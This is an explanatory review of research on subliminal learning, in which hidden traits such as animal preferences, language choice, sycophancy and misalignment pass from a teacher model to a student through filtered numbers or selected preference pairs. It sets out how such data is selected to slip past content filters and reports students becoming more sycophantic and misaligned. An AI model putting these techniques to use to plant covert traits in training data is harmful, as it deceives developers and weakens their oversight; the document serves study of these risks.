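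The steering account also offers a reason why some traits fail to transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often Qwen named the animal when they added the teacher vector directly, and how often a student named it after training on the numbers. The two rates had a correlation of 0.75, though with only 16 animals the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. Raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had a steering rate of zero and none of them transferred, although a small shift in the log-odds of a rare animal could have gone unnoticed. Peacocks were an exception, because steering worked well but the student had learned nothing after two passes through the data. After ten, it named peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

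On this account, the cat vector makes a model speak well of cats and also changes the numbers it generates, in ways that have no meaning and differ from model to model. The filter removes only the meaningful traces. A student with the same weights can best reproduce the changed numbers by learning the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. In a different model, the vector that produces those numbers, if one exists, need not be related to cats. Students learned even random vectors from their teachers' numbers, although these vectors produced no recognisable trait.

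### Evidence against a single vector

Hadley and Gultepe compared students of two kinds of teacher, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some teachers had a system prompt about an animal, and others had a steering vector for it. Both kinds of student came to prefer the animal. In students of steered teachers, fine-tuning reproduced the steering vector at the same layer where the teacher had been steered. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match.

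That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the vector came from prompts of the form "Tell me about cats", not from the teacher's system prompt during number writing. A prompted student could have learned the vector that Blank and colleagues describe and still fail to match this one. Hadley and Gultepe avoided this problem in a second test by freezing the student's weights and training only a steering vector at one layer. This transferred the trait better than LoRA did on a steered teacher's numbers, but failed on a prompted teacher's numbers. A system prompt changes activations at every layer and also what the model attends to, and one vector at one layer seems to be a poor substitute in these two models. Blank and colleagues mostly worked with other models and sometimes added their vectors at all layers, so both sets of results can be right.

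The small image classifiers are another exception to the steering account, although the theorem covers them. A bias term adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations, much as steering does, but when Blank and colleagues trained only the bias terms of a student classifier, its accuracy on digits stayed close to chance.

Nief and colleagues found that the learned change also depends heavily on the context. They fine-tuned Qwen on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student named the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with the same system prompt, 13.0% with an empty one, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. The student therefore appears to have learned to add the vector when it encounters text that was present throughout training, rather than regardless of the prompt.

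### Compatibility with the log-linear model

Entangled tokens are a special case in the log-linear model. They are one reason why a list containing "087" might have a response vector that points slightly towards owls. The model allows for many other reasons, and its response vectors depend on the whole list, so it is consistent with the shuffling result. It also accommodates divergence tokens, because a list's trait score is a sum over its tokens and divergence tokens are the positions with the largest terms.

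The steering account is the one most similar to the log-linear model, since both describe a system prompt and a fine-tuning run as shifts in a common direction. But the steering account requires a fixed vector at a particular layer, while the log-linear model requires only that the shifts have similar effects on log-probabilities. Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students are therefore evidence against the steering account but not against the log-linear model. The wolf experiment is a problem for both, because neither explains why a shift under one system prompt should vanish under another.

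The log-linear model also applies to data that no biased teacher wrote. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that prompted subliminal learning closely resembles selecting preference pairs by trait score. In both cases, the system prompt influences the dataset only through the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. The random-number experiment is similar, but it selects single tokens.

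That experiment also shows a limit of treating response vectors as fixed during training. The contributions do add up, but at least for random numbers they change as the model learns. If the vectors stayed fixed, it should hardly matter whether the scores come from the original model or from one that has already trained on the numbers. When Long and Paulo scored the numbers with the original model, leaving out the unfavourable ones raised the elephant rate only to between 25% and 28%, compared with 80% when they used the trained model's scores. Leaving out the favourable ones still lowered the rate to 3% when they removed 27% of the tokens. The most effective numbers also differed between runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds or data orders.

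## How data, adapter rank and optimiser decide whether the trait is learned

Researchers have trained copies of the same Qwen model on 10,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. Some students then named the cat more than half the time and others never did, depending on settings unrelated to cats. The amount of data, the rank of the LoRA adapter and the optimiser all affect whether a student learns the trait, partly because the numbers are a distorted, noisy signal of it.

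### Why the first step points in the wrong direction

Chen and colleagues studied a simplified case in which the teacher is Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B with a steering vector, Δ_T, added to its activations in nearly every layer. The vector makes the model name a particular animal. The student is the same model with its own vector, Δ_S, added in the same layers. Training on the teacher's number sequences changes only Δ_S, which starts at zero. The cosine between Δ_S and Δ_T directly measures how much of the trait the student has learned.

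Consider one position in a number sequence. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the added vector, and let π₀ and π_T be the next-token probabilities of the original model and the teacher. For a small Δ_T, the teacher's logits differ from the original ones by about JΔ_T, and the softmax turns this into a difference in probabilities:

π_T − π₀ ≈ ΛJΔ_T, where Λ = diag(π₀) − π₀π₀ᵀ

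If the student trains to match the teacher's full probabilities, its first step is in the direction

Jᵀ(π_T − π₀) ≈ JᵀΛJ · Δ_T = FΔ_T

Averaged over all positions, F is the Fisher matrix from the theorem on one small step, computed for the added vector instead of the weights. The first step therefore follows FΔ_T, not Δ_T. This exaggerates the parts of the teacher's vector that strongly affect the numbers and almost removes the parts that hardly affect them, even if the latter make the model like cats.

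As in that theorem, the step never points away from the trait, but the angle between the step and the trait direction can be large. More data only makes the estimate of FΔ_T more precise and doesn't reduce this angle.

To check the explanation, Chen and colleagues estimated F from ordinary number sequences and partly inverted it. This made the first step point much closer to Δ_T for all five animals tested. The experiment supports the theory, but it doesn't offer a way to recover an unknown trait, because they used Δ_T itself to choose the strength of the inversion.

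### How further steps help and then hurt

Ordinary training also inverts F, only gradually. Each step changes Δ_S by about ηF(Δ_T − Δ_S), where η is the learning rate. Along a direction in which F has eigenvalue λ, the student has recovered this fraction of the teacher's vector after k steps:

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

Steep directions, with large eigenvalues, recover quickly. Flat ones take much longer, but with perfect targets they all get there in the end.

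In most experiments, the student trains only on tokens sampled from the teacher, not on the teacher's full probabilities. The samples match those probabilities on average, but any finite dataset contains too many of some tokens and too few of others. With N independent tokens, this gives the gradient an error with covariance of about F/N. The error is the same on every pass through the data, so it accumulates during training. After long training, the typical error in the student's vector is 1/√(λN), which is largest in the flat directions, where λ is small.

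An example with two directions shows the trade-off. Suppose F has an eigenvalue of 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one, and Δ_T has components of 0.6 and 0.8. With η = 1, the student recovers the steep component in a single step. The flat component takes hundreds of steps:

| Steps | Flat component without noise | Cosine with Δ_T without noise | Typical error in flat component, 100 tokens | Typical error in flat component, 10,000 tokens |
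|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The errors in the last two columns combine the noise with the part of the vector that the student has not yet learned. An untrained student would have an error of 0.8. With 100 tokens, the error is lowest after about 50 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is higher than the untrained student's. With 10,000 tokens, the error falls until about step 415 and then hardly changes.

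### Full probabilities and sampled tokens

Chen and colleagues compared training on full probabilities with training on sampled tokens, using the same number sequences. At the start of training, the gradients from the two were nearly identical, and both aligned poorly with Δ_T. The results differed only after further training.

When Qwen was trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, 500 sequences were enough to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly. After 10,000 steps, recovery was 99% in the steepest group of directions and 77% in the flattest. With sampled tokens, the student's vector stayed well short of the teacher's even after training on tens of thousands of sequences. A few hundred sequences therefore contain enough information to identify the trait, and additional sequences mainly help average out the sampling noise.

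The noise also limited how long training helped. With sampled tokens from 500 sequences, the error was lowest after 100 steps and had risen to 2.76 by step 1,000, on a scale where an untrained vector scores 1. Each doubling of the data moved the minimum later, to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 steps. Sampling new replies to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts, as expected if the noise comes from the replies.

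On this account, recovery is harder for some animals and models than for others. Gemma's animal vectors lie more in directions that barely affect the numbers it generates, which fits its poorer recovery.

The theory treats F as constant and the student as a single vector. Students that learn through LoRA or full fine-tuning can change in many more ways, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the same noise explains how much data these students need. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides some evidence from LoRA students of the small model Pythia-160M. These students wrote continuations of ordinary text and were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Training on a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as training on 20,000 texts.

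Full probabilities may also help because they include the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. Tang and colleagues tested this in a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer of a preference for bears but did not eliminate it. So less noise is probably not the only advantage of full probabilities, at least in this model.

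### New examples and repeated ones

If sampling noise is the obstacle, repeating the same sequences should help less than adding new ones. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, tested this by training every student on 60,000 rows and varying only how many were distinct. The trait grew stronger with more distinct examples, then levelled off.

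More data also made the trait more specific. With few examples, students of a tiger-loving teacher often came to prefer lions, and students of a dolphin-loving teacher could come to prefer whales. For each of 16 animals, Dong and colleagues checked whether students of a teacher that loved it gained more preference for it than for any other animal on a fixed list. This was true of 2 animals with 1,000 examples and 14 with 40,000. The result fits the earlier calculation for the owl and eagle prompts, because it takes more data to distinguish the small differences between two similar prompts from noise.

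A more worrying trait also grew stronger with more data. Students of a teacher with an "evil" system prompt gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test prompts after 10,000 off-task examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. Five human annotators found slightly higher rates. A developer who tests a small pilot dataset could miss a trait that appears after training on the full dataset.

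Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested repetition in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* by training students on the same 10,000 cat sequences for 40 passes. The students memorised the sequences within a few passes and soon stopped improving on new ones. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but students with high-rank adapters ended up with a weaker preference than after two passes through 25,800 distinct sequences.

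The slow rise is compatible with the theory that too many steps make the student's vector worse. The noise points in random directions, so it reduces the match between the two vectors mostly by adding unrelated changes, while the component along the trait can keep growing. The student's preference for cats then strengthens as the student also becomes less like its teacher in other ways.

Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the dataset explained most of the variation in transfer, while the seed used for training mattered much less. This is a further hint that the noise is fixed when the teacher writes the data.

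Very large datasets also weaken the rule that teacher and student must share a base model. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama model then named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57% to 80%. Tang and colleagues found a similar contrast among Pythia models. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students had a higher probability for the teacher's animal than every control student. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% did. The typical gain among them was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 for the same model.

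### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues concluded from their experiments that subliminal learning is "a LoRA artifact". They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes on 10,000 number sequences, with the same learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal, averaged over six datasets:

| LoRA rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl |
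|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 10.9 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 35.3 | 21.4 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 71.9 | 13.5 |
| 256 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 |

For each animal, the preference transferred best at an intermediate adapter rank, and it did not transfer with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. Nief and colleagues suggested that a student can reproduce the numbers either by memorising how often the teacher uses each digit or by learning the preference entangled with those digits. On this view, the student learns the preference only at some ranks.

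Feng and colleagues dispute the comparison because a single learning rate doesn't suit every rank. Both groups set α equal to the rank r, so LoRA's scaling factor α/r is always 1. Under this convention, smaller adapters need larger learning rates. Feng and colleagues reproduced the hump with the same Qwen model at the shared rate of 0.0002, but it disappeared when they chose the best rate for each rank, and the lowest ranks then learned the trait most strongly.

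They then varied the amount of data:

| Trait | Distinct sequences | Student | Answers naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 8 | 62% |
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 128 | 0% |
| Cat | 25,800 | Rank 1 | 87% |
| Cat | 25,800 | Full fine-tuning | 3% |
| Owl | 250,000 | Rank 2 | 98% |
| Owl | 250,000 | Rank 256 | 96% |
| Owl | 1,000,000 | Full fine-tuning | 86% |

With 500,000 cat sequences, models trained at every adapter rank and with full fine-tuning learned a strong preference for cats. For dogs, full fine-tuning needed a million sequences. Subliminal learning can therefore still occur with large updates, but it requires far more data.

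The reply shows that a student can learn an animal preference from numbers without a low-rank adapter, and that the failure at low ranks came from the learning rate. Training at high ranks did fail with 10,000 sequences, but not with larger datasets. Claims about the best rank are therefore hard to interpret unless they give the dataset size.

It is less clear how often the effect would appear in ordinary training, because Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most strongly, excluding students that no longer wrote coherent text. A developer would normally pick the rate that produces the best predictions on new data. With rates picked that way, students still acquired preferences for cats and dolphins at low adapter ranks, but students of owl-loving and dog-loving teachers acquired little of their teachers' preferences at any rank.

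Careful tuning also changes which traits seem able to transfer. At rank 1 with a suitable learning rate, Feng and colleagues found strong transfer for frogs and rabbits, which had failed to transfer in Blank and colleagues' experiments, and also for kangaroos, though only within a narrow range of learning rates. Leopards still didn't transfer reliably. Some of the earlier failures therefore reflect the training settings rather than a limit on which traits the numbers can transmit.

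### Why small adapters need less data

Feng and colleagues found that LoRA makes a model more likely to learn hidden traits, although it is often thought to limit side effects because it restricts how much fine-tuning can change the model. They suspected that any such restriction, known as regularisation, would have the same effect, so they added a penalty that shrinks the adapter's weights after every training step. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-128 student never named the cat without the penalty but named it 78% of the time with it, more often than a rank-8 student trained without the penalty.

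One explanation is that learning the trait is a simpler way to fit the data than memorising the sequences. Memorising requires a more complicated change with each new sequence, while one general shift towards cats slightly improves the predictions for all of them. A small adapter has little room to memorise, a penalty discourages it, and a large dataset makes it impractical.

The weight changes support this. The penalty concentrated nearly all of the rank-128 student's update in about one direction per weight matrix. The update of the student fully fine-tuned on a million owl sequences was spread over more than a thousand directions. Keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix reduced the owl rate from 86% to 2%. But when Feng and colleagues scaled this direction up to the size of the whole update, the rate was 52%, and with the top eight directions it returned to 86%. The preference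 was therefore concentrated in a few of the update's many directions.

Some of those other changes could come from sampling noise. A larger adapter has more directions for fitting chance patterns in the dataset, so it needs more data before the shared signal dominates. Feng and colleagues suggest something similar, but no experiment has yet measured the noise in LoRA students.

Learning also depends on how the teacher got its trait. When a trained steering vector gave the teacher its preference, 10,000 sequences were enough for the student to learn it with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and adapter rank made no difference. Numbers from steered teachers may carry a stronger or simpler signal than numbers from prompted ones. Even with prompted teachers, the strong effect of rank is partly specific to number sequences, since rank matters less when students train on selected preference pairs.

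Feng and colleagues also used a teacher that answers in French when a question contains a female name. Students trained on its probabilities for about 91,000 number sequences learned this behaviour most strongly at LoRA ranks 3 to 8 and less at ranks 1 and 2. The teacher's behaviour seemed to need about three directions, so a lower-rank adapter may have been unable to represent it. Students trained with full fine-tuning didn't learn the behaviour at any learning rate tested, although they matched the teacher's probabilities as closely as the LoRA students did. Enough data makes full fine-tuning work for animal preferences, but this may not extend to more complicated behaviour.

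### Adam and plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent, usually called SGD, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. If one weight has a gradient of 100 and another has a gradient of 0.1, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. The learning rate must be low enough to keep the first weight stable, so the second hardly moves. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

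Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students at rank 8 on 10,000 number sequences. The students learned to like cats with Adam but not with plain SGD. A small share of the adapter's parameters had very large gradients, which dominated the SGD updates. The signal for liking cats was weak but consistent, and it depended on the other parameters. The researchers argue that this is why SGD failed.

Two further tests support the explanation. Blank and colleagues adjusted the learning rates until both optimisers reached a similar training loss, and the student trained with SGD still did not learn the trait. They then froze the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients, to which Adam gave the smallest scaling factors, and applied the same factor to all the others. The student learned the trait, even though its updates no longer adapted to each parameter. Adam seems to help mainly by preventing a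 few parameters from dominating the updates, though Blank and colleagues say they have no principled explanation for why this scaling is necessary.

Other results show that Adam isn't always necessary. Nief and colleagues reported that SGD worked about as well as AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, with the same Qwen model, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M with plain SGD, including under full fine-tuning, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs.

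Feng and colleagues partly reconcile these results. They compared students with rank-8 adapters after 4,500 training steps, using a learning rate of 3 for SGD and 0.0002 for AdamW. Students trained with SGD learned the preference for cats from 100,000 distinct sequences, but not from 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. Students trained with AdamW learned it even from the repeated data. The optimiser therefore seems to affect how much data the student needs, just as rank does. This doesn't explain why Nief and colleagues succeeded with SGD on only 10,000 sequences.

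### The trait is present before the answers show it

Nearly all these comparisons measure how often a student names an animal in sampled answers, which can miss a growing preference. Feng and colleagues also gave students the start of an answer, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measured the probability of the animal's name as the next token. This probability started to rise before the sampled rate did.

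The trait can take a long time to appear in sampled outputs. In one full fine-tuning run on 500,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the rate at which the model sampled "cat" stayed close to zero for about a thousand steps and then rose sharply, although the probability of "cat" had been rising smoothly since the start of training.

Part of the jump comes from nucleus sampling, which many models use to pick tokens. It draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 80%. Suppose a student model, asked for its favourite animal, gives "dolphin" a probability of 50%, "elephant" 32% and "cat" 10%. The first two already exceed 80%, so the student never answers "cat". If training raises "cat" to 15% and lowers the others to 47% and 30%, "cat" enters the set, and its share of the answers jumps from zero to 16%.

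The wording of the test can also hide a preference. Many of the student models that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

The effect of rank also looks much smaller when measured in log-probabilities. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL students on 100,000 number sequences for each of six traits. The log-probability of the trait's answer rose by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, and it rose in all 12 students at each rank. Nief and colleagues had seen almost no preference for cats or owls at rank 256, but they used another model and a tenth as much data, so the choice of measure may explain only part of the difference. A rise of 3.42 makes an answer about 31 times as probable, but an answer that was very rare before training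 can still be too rare to appear in a test.

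## Selecting ordinary preference data by its correlation with a trait

The log-linear model implies that the training data doesn't have to be written by a teacher with the trait, as it is in the number experiments. Any large collection of text should contain examples that happen to push a model towards owls, and their trait scores should identify them. Aden-Ali and colleagues turned this prediction into a method called logit-linear selection, which is the main test of their account. They score every pair in an existing preference dataset, keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student on them. The student should then behave as if it had the trait's system prompt.

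### The score of a preference pair

The teacher writes nothing here and only scores the data, so we call it the selector. For each pair, it computes the log-probabilities of both responses with the trait's system prompt s and without it. The score is

w = [log Pr(r⁺ | p, s) − log Pr(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one under the system prompt, and the second is its lead without the prompt. Rearranging the terms gives the trait score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. In the log-linear model,

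w ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)⟩

A high score therefore means the difference between the two response vectors points along the trait direction. The method needs four log-probabilities per pair and no gradients.

Suppose a user asks how to keep basil fresh. The chosen answer recommends a glass of water and the rejected one recommends the fridge. The log-probabilities below are invented:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
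|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | −42.0 | −45.0 | 3.0 |
| "You really love owls" | −43.1 | −46.6 | 3.5 |
| Change (trait score) | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0.5 |

The owl prompt makes both answers less probable, perhaps because it makes the model more likely to mention owls. It lowers the rejected answer's probability by a larger factor, so the pair scores 0.5, and the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one rise by a factor of about 1.65. Nothing in the advice about basil explains this difference. If the annotators had preferred the answer about the fridge, the score would have been −0.5.

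The example also shows why pairs work better than single responses. The chosen answer has a trait score of −1.1, but much of that drop would affect any answer that doesn't mention an owl. Ranking single responses would therefore mainly select the answers whose probability the system prompt lowers least. Subtracting the rejected answer's score removes the part of the drop that both answers share.

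Differences can build up over more tokens in long responses, so the method in *Subliminal Effects* divides each score by the length of the response. It also discards pairs with negative scores. If both basil answers have 20 tokens, the pair's normalised score is 0.025.

If the scores are normally distributed around zero, the top tenth of pairs have an average score 1.75 standard deviations above zero. The top tenth of the pairs with positive scores are the top twentieth of the whole dataset, and their average is 2.06 standard deviations.

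### Animals, languages and a despotic persona

Aden-Ali and colleagues applied the method to Tulu 2.5, a standard collection of preference pairs for training helpful assistants. Shetty writes that they scored the pairs with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, kept the top tenth, and removed examples directly related to the trait. They then trained the student models on the remaining pairs with DPO. They used no system prompt in training or testing.

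To test for animal preferences, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct the selector to love a particular animal and mention it in everything it wrote. They removed every pair that mentioned the animal. They then gave each student ten general-knowledge prompts, sampled 100 answers to each and counted how many mentioned the animal. Training on the selected pairs made these mentions more common. For example, one student, asked for the basics of personal budgeting, compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes.

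This test is stricter than asking for a favourite animal, because advice about budgeting would not normally mention elephants. Counting words requires no judge, but the count would include phrases such as "the elephant in the room" and is hard to interpret without the original model's count for comparison. The 1,000 answers come from only ten prompts, so a single prompt can have a large influence. A model that mentions elephants in half of its answers to one prompt, and nowhere else, would score 5%.

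In the language experiments, the system prompt told the selector to answer only in a particular language, such as Spanish, whatever the language of the question. Although the researchers restricted the training data to English, students began to answer in the target language. This result is harder to explain by a shared topic than the animal result, because the English text contained no Spanish to imitate.

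The result depends on the language filter, and selection magnifies the effect of any filtering mistakes. Suppose a filtered dataset of 740,000 pairs still contains 74 in which the chosen answer is in Spanish and the rejected one is in English. The Spanish prompt makes Spanish answers much more likely, so nearly all 74 pairs would receive top scores. If the method keeps 25,000 pairs, the share of these mixed-language pairs rises from 0.01% to about 0.3%. Adding the same number of Spanish answers to randomly chosen English pairs would show whether that many can change a student's language.

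The third kind of target was a despotic persona. After training on the selected pairs, students gave answers that a language model judged to be more misaligned. This result depends on the judge, unlike a count of animal names.

Aden-Ali and colleagues report that a selected subset keeps its effect across models with different architectures, but the evidence varies with the trait. In the animal experiments, they selected data with OLMo2-7B-Instruct and trained both that model and others on it. The persona experiments also trained models other than the one that selected the data. For the instruction-following task, presumably the one about languages, *Subliminal Effects* lists OLMo2-7B-Instruct as both the model that selected the data and the model trained on it.

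### Replications and the effect of training settings

The most detailed replication is in an appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, whose main subject is recovering a hidden prompt from training data. The researchers used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct as the selector, a much smaller model than the original selector. They removed duplicates and very long texts and cut every response to its first 20 tokens, which left 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5. They then kept the 25,000 pairs (about 3.4%) with the highest normalised scores. If the scores were normally distributed, these pairs would average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

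The students were the selector itself and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Rnj-1 and OLMo-3-7B. Each trained with a rank-64 adapter for a single pass, about 390 updates of 64 pairs. The settings matched the original ones except that β was 0.08 instead of 0.04. The control was training on 25,000 random pairs from the same pool.

One set of pairs targeted sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. To measure it, the researchers asked students 500 factual questions in which the user tentatively suggested an answer, then subtracted each student's accuracy when the suggestion was wrong from its accuracy when the suggestion was right. The other set targeted misalignment, which they tested with 35 open-ended questions. Training on the selected pairs strengthened both traits more than training on random pairs did, including in students other than the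 model used to select the pairs.

The random control matters because preference training can change sycophancy even when the data isn't selected for it. But the control doesn't show how well hidden the signal was in the selected data. The appendix lists filters for length and duplicates but none for content. The first 20 tokens of an answer often set its tone, and a chosen answer that opens by praising the user would be visibly sycophantic. For misalignment, a pair could give a similar hint if the chosen answer starts to comply with a dubious request and the rejected answer refuses.

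GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment and coherence, each out of 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 25 for coherence. The researchers lowered the coherence threshold from the 50 used by Betley and colleagues because answers between 25 and 50 were usually readable but focused on harm and neglected the question. With the lower threshold, text from students damaged by training could also count as misaligned. Comparing against students trained on random pairs does not fully rule this out, since pairs with extreme scores may do more damage than average ones. A better control would use pairs with equally high scores for a harmless trait, such as a love of owls. This would also show whether selecting pairs for a trait strengthens that trait in particular.

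Feng and colleagues excluded learning rates at which students' open-ended answers became incoherent. They tested the method on natural preference data and on synthetic pairs, in which a model wrote the chosen response under the trait's system prompt and the rejected one under a default prompt. Training on the highest-scoring synthetic pairs transferred the trait more strongly than training on a random set of the same size. The chosen responses in both sets were written under the trait's system prompt, so the score identifies a useful difference among responses written under the same system prompt.

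These experiments also clarified, at least for now, how transfer depends on adapter rank. In preliminary runs, the same group had trained OLMo-2-1B on the top 5% of pairs to give it a preference for owls. Mentions of owls in stories and everyday answers rose with LoRA rank, the reverse of the trend for number sequences, although one-word answers about a favourite animal didn't show this reversal. The later study covered several datasets and selection strengths, again with the learning rate tuned for each rank. Transfer fell with rank in some cases and stayed roughly flat in others. Wherever the trait transferred, it was stronger with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning. The reversed trend therefore seems specific to one set-up and not a general difference between preference pairs and number sequences.

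The effect of β is harder to explain with the theory. On 15,000 pairs from SHP, another preference dataset, a larger β strengthened transfer at every adapter size and under full fine-tuning. With a small β, the trait did not transfer, even though the log-linear argument is simplest when β is close to zero. Feng and colleagues interpret β as another form of regularisation, since a larger value keeps the student closer to the reference model.

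The size of the shift might reconcile the two. With a small β, training keeps pushing on pairs the student has already learned, which could move the student beyond the range where response vectors stay fixed. A larger β reduces the weight of those pairs and might keep the student within that range. The theory would then be right about the direction of the push, but only until training moves the student out of that range. Measuring the trait throughout a run with small β would test this explanation, because the trait should appear early and then fade.

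### Transfer between different models

Selected preference pairs seem to work on models unrelated to the selector, whereas a teacher's number sequences usually work only on copies of that teacher. *Subliminal Effects* quotes a typical case from Cloud and colleagues, in which numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student.

The failure also occurs outside animal preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that was better than its student at counting letters. Training on the teacher's answers to 11,000 prompts improved a Qwen3.6 student that shared the teacher's base model by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a modified set-up. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn the skill.

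In small models, however, the barrier is incomplete. When Tang and colleagues counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, they also covered teachers and students that shared only some features:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
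| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

It would be rare for more than 5% of students to beat every control by chance, so some transfer occurred in every row. But the median gains in the last three rows are small, even though they exclude students that failed to beat the controls.

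Ordinary text transfers traits between large models much more easily. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma 3 12B wrote short answers to everyday instructions under a prompt to express love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The researchers used about a hundred keyword patterns per target to remove explicit and implicit references. They then gave GPT-5-mini the target and examples of how Gemma hinted at it, and had it check each remaining answer three times. They dropped an answer if any check detected a trace of the sentiment.

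Within about 300 training steps, students based on Qwen3 14B, OLMo2 13B and two Gemma models all began to name the target as a favourite. Qwen seemed about as susceptible as the model that generated the data. The first version of the experiment had no control trained on neutral text, so ordinary fine-tuning might have made the models more likely to state a preference. The researchers later added such controls, and the controls did not show the preferences.

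The log-linear model predicts some transfer of this kind if different models share response vectors, as Syla and Li assume. It is difficult to explain why the prediction holds for prose but mostly fails for numbers.

In Blank and colleagues' steering account, a vector's effects on meaning are shared between models, but its effects on numbers are mostly specific to each model. If so, a trait could pass to another model through prose even when it could not pass through numbers.

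To test this, Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for four animals and six emotions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They steered each model with its own vector and measured whether this helped it predict text that one of the two models had written under the same trait. Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text. Steering OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder for it to predict, as the explanation implies. But it had no effect on OLMo's predictions of Qwen's ordinary text about the traits, although a shared effect should have improved them. When the two models were versions of OLMo-3-7B, steering one helped it predict both the numbers and the ordinary text written by the other.

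The test is therefore better evidence that numbers carry model-specific effects than that prose carries shared ones. A vector applied at a single strength may be too crude to improve predictions of another model's wording, even if both models represent the trait similarly. The success of selected pairs and filtered prose is stronger evidence for shared effects than this test is against them.

Under the log-linear model, the distinction can be a matter of degree. Let ρ be the correlation, across preference pairs, between the selector's scores and the scores the student would compute. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the selector's top tenth averages 1.75ρ standard deviations on the student's scale. With ρ = 0.3, the average is 0.53, and the student needs about three times as many pairs to get the same total effect as from pairs selected by its own scores. With ρ = 0.01, it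 needs a hundred times as many. Number sequences could be like the second case, which would fit the earlier result in which a Llama model picked up a faint preference for cats from a million of a Qwen teacher's number sequences.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer between two models could be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Some training checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse. A correlation has the same value in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference. The strength of transfer must also depend on how clearly the teacher expresses the trait in its data and how readily the student learns it.

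ρ may also be high for prose simply because the text still hints at the trait. The filtered answers in *Subliminal Learning Across Models* did contain hints. Answers in the New York data recommended public transport as a solution to climate change, and one answer in the Catholic data compared homework to a thorny crown. A commenter on the post gave Claude Opus 4.5 a thousand answers from each dataset, without the most overt examples, and asked what the data promoted. The model identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. Feng and colleagues, who call this kind of experiment phantom transfer, report that later investigations attributed its success across models to such hints.

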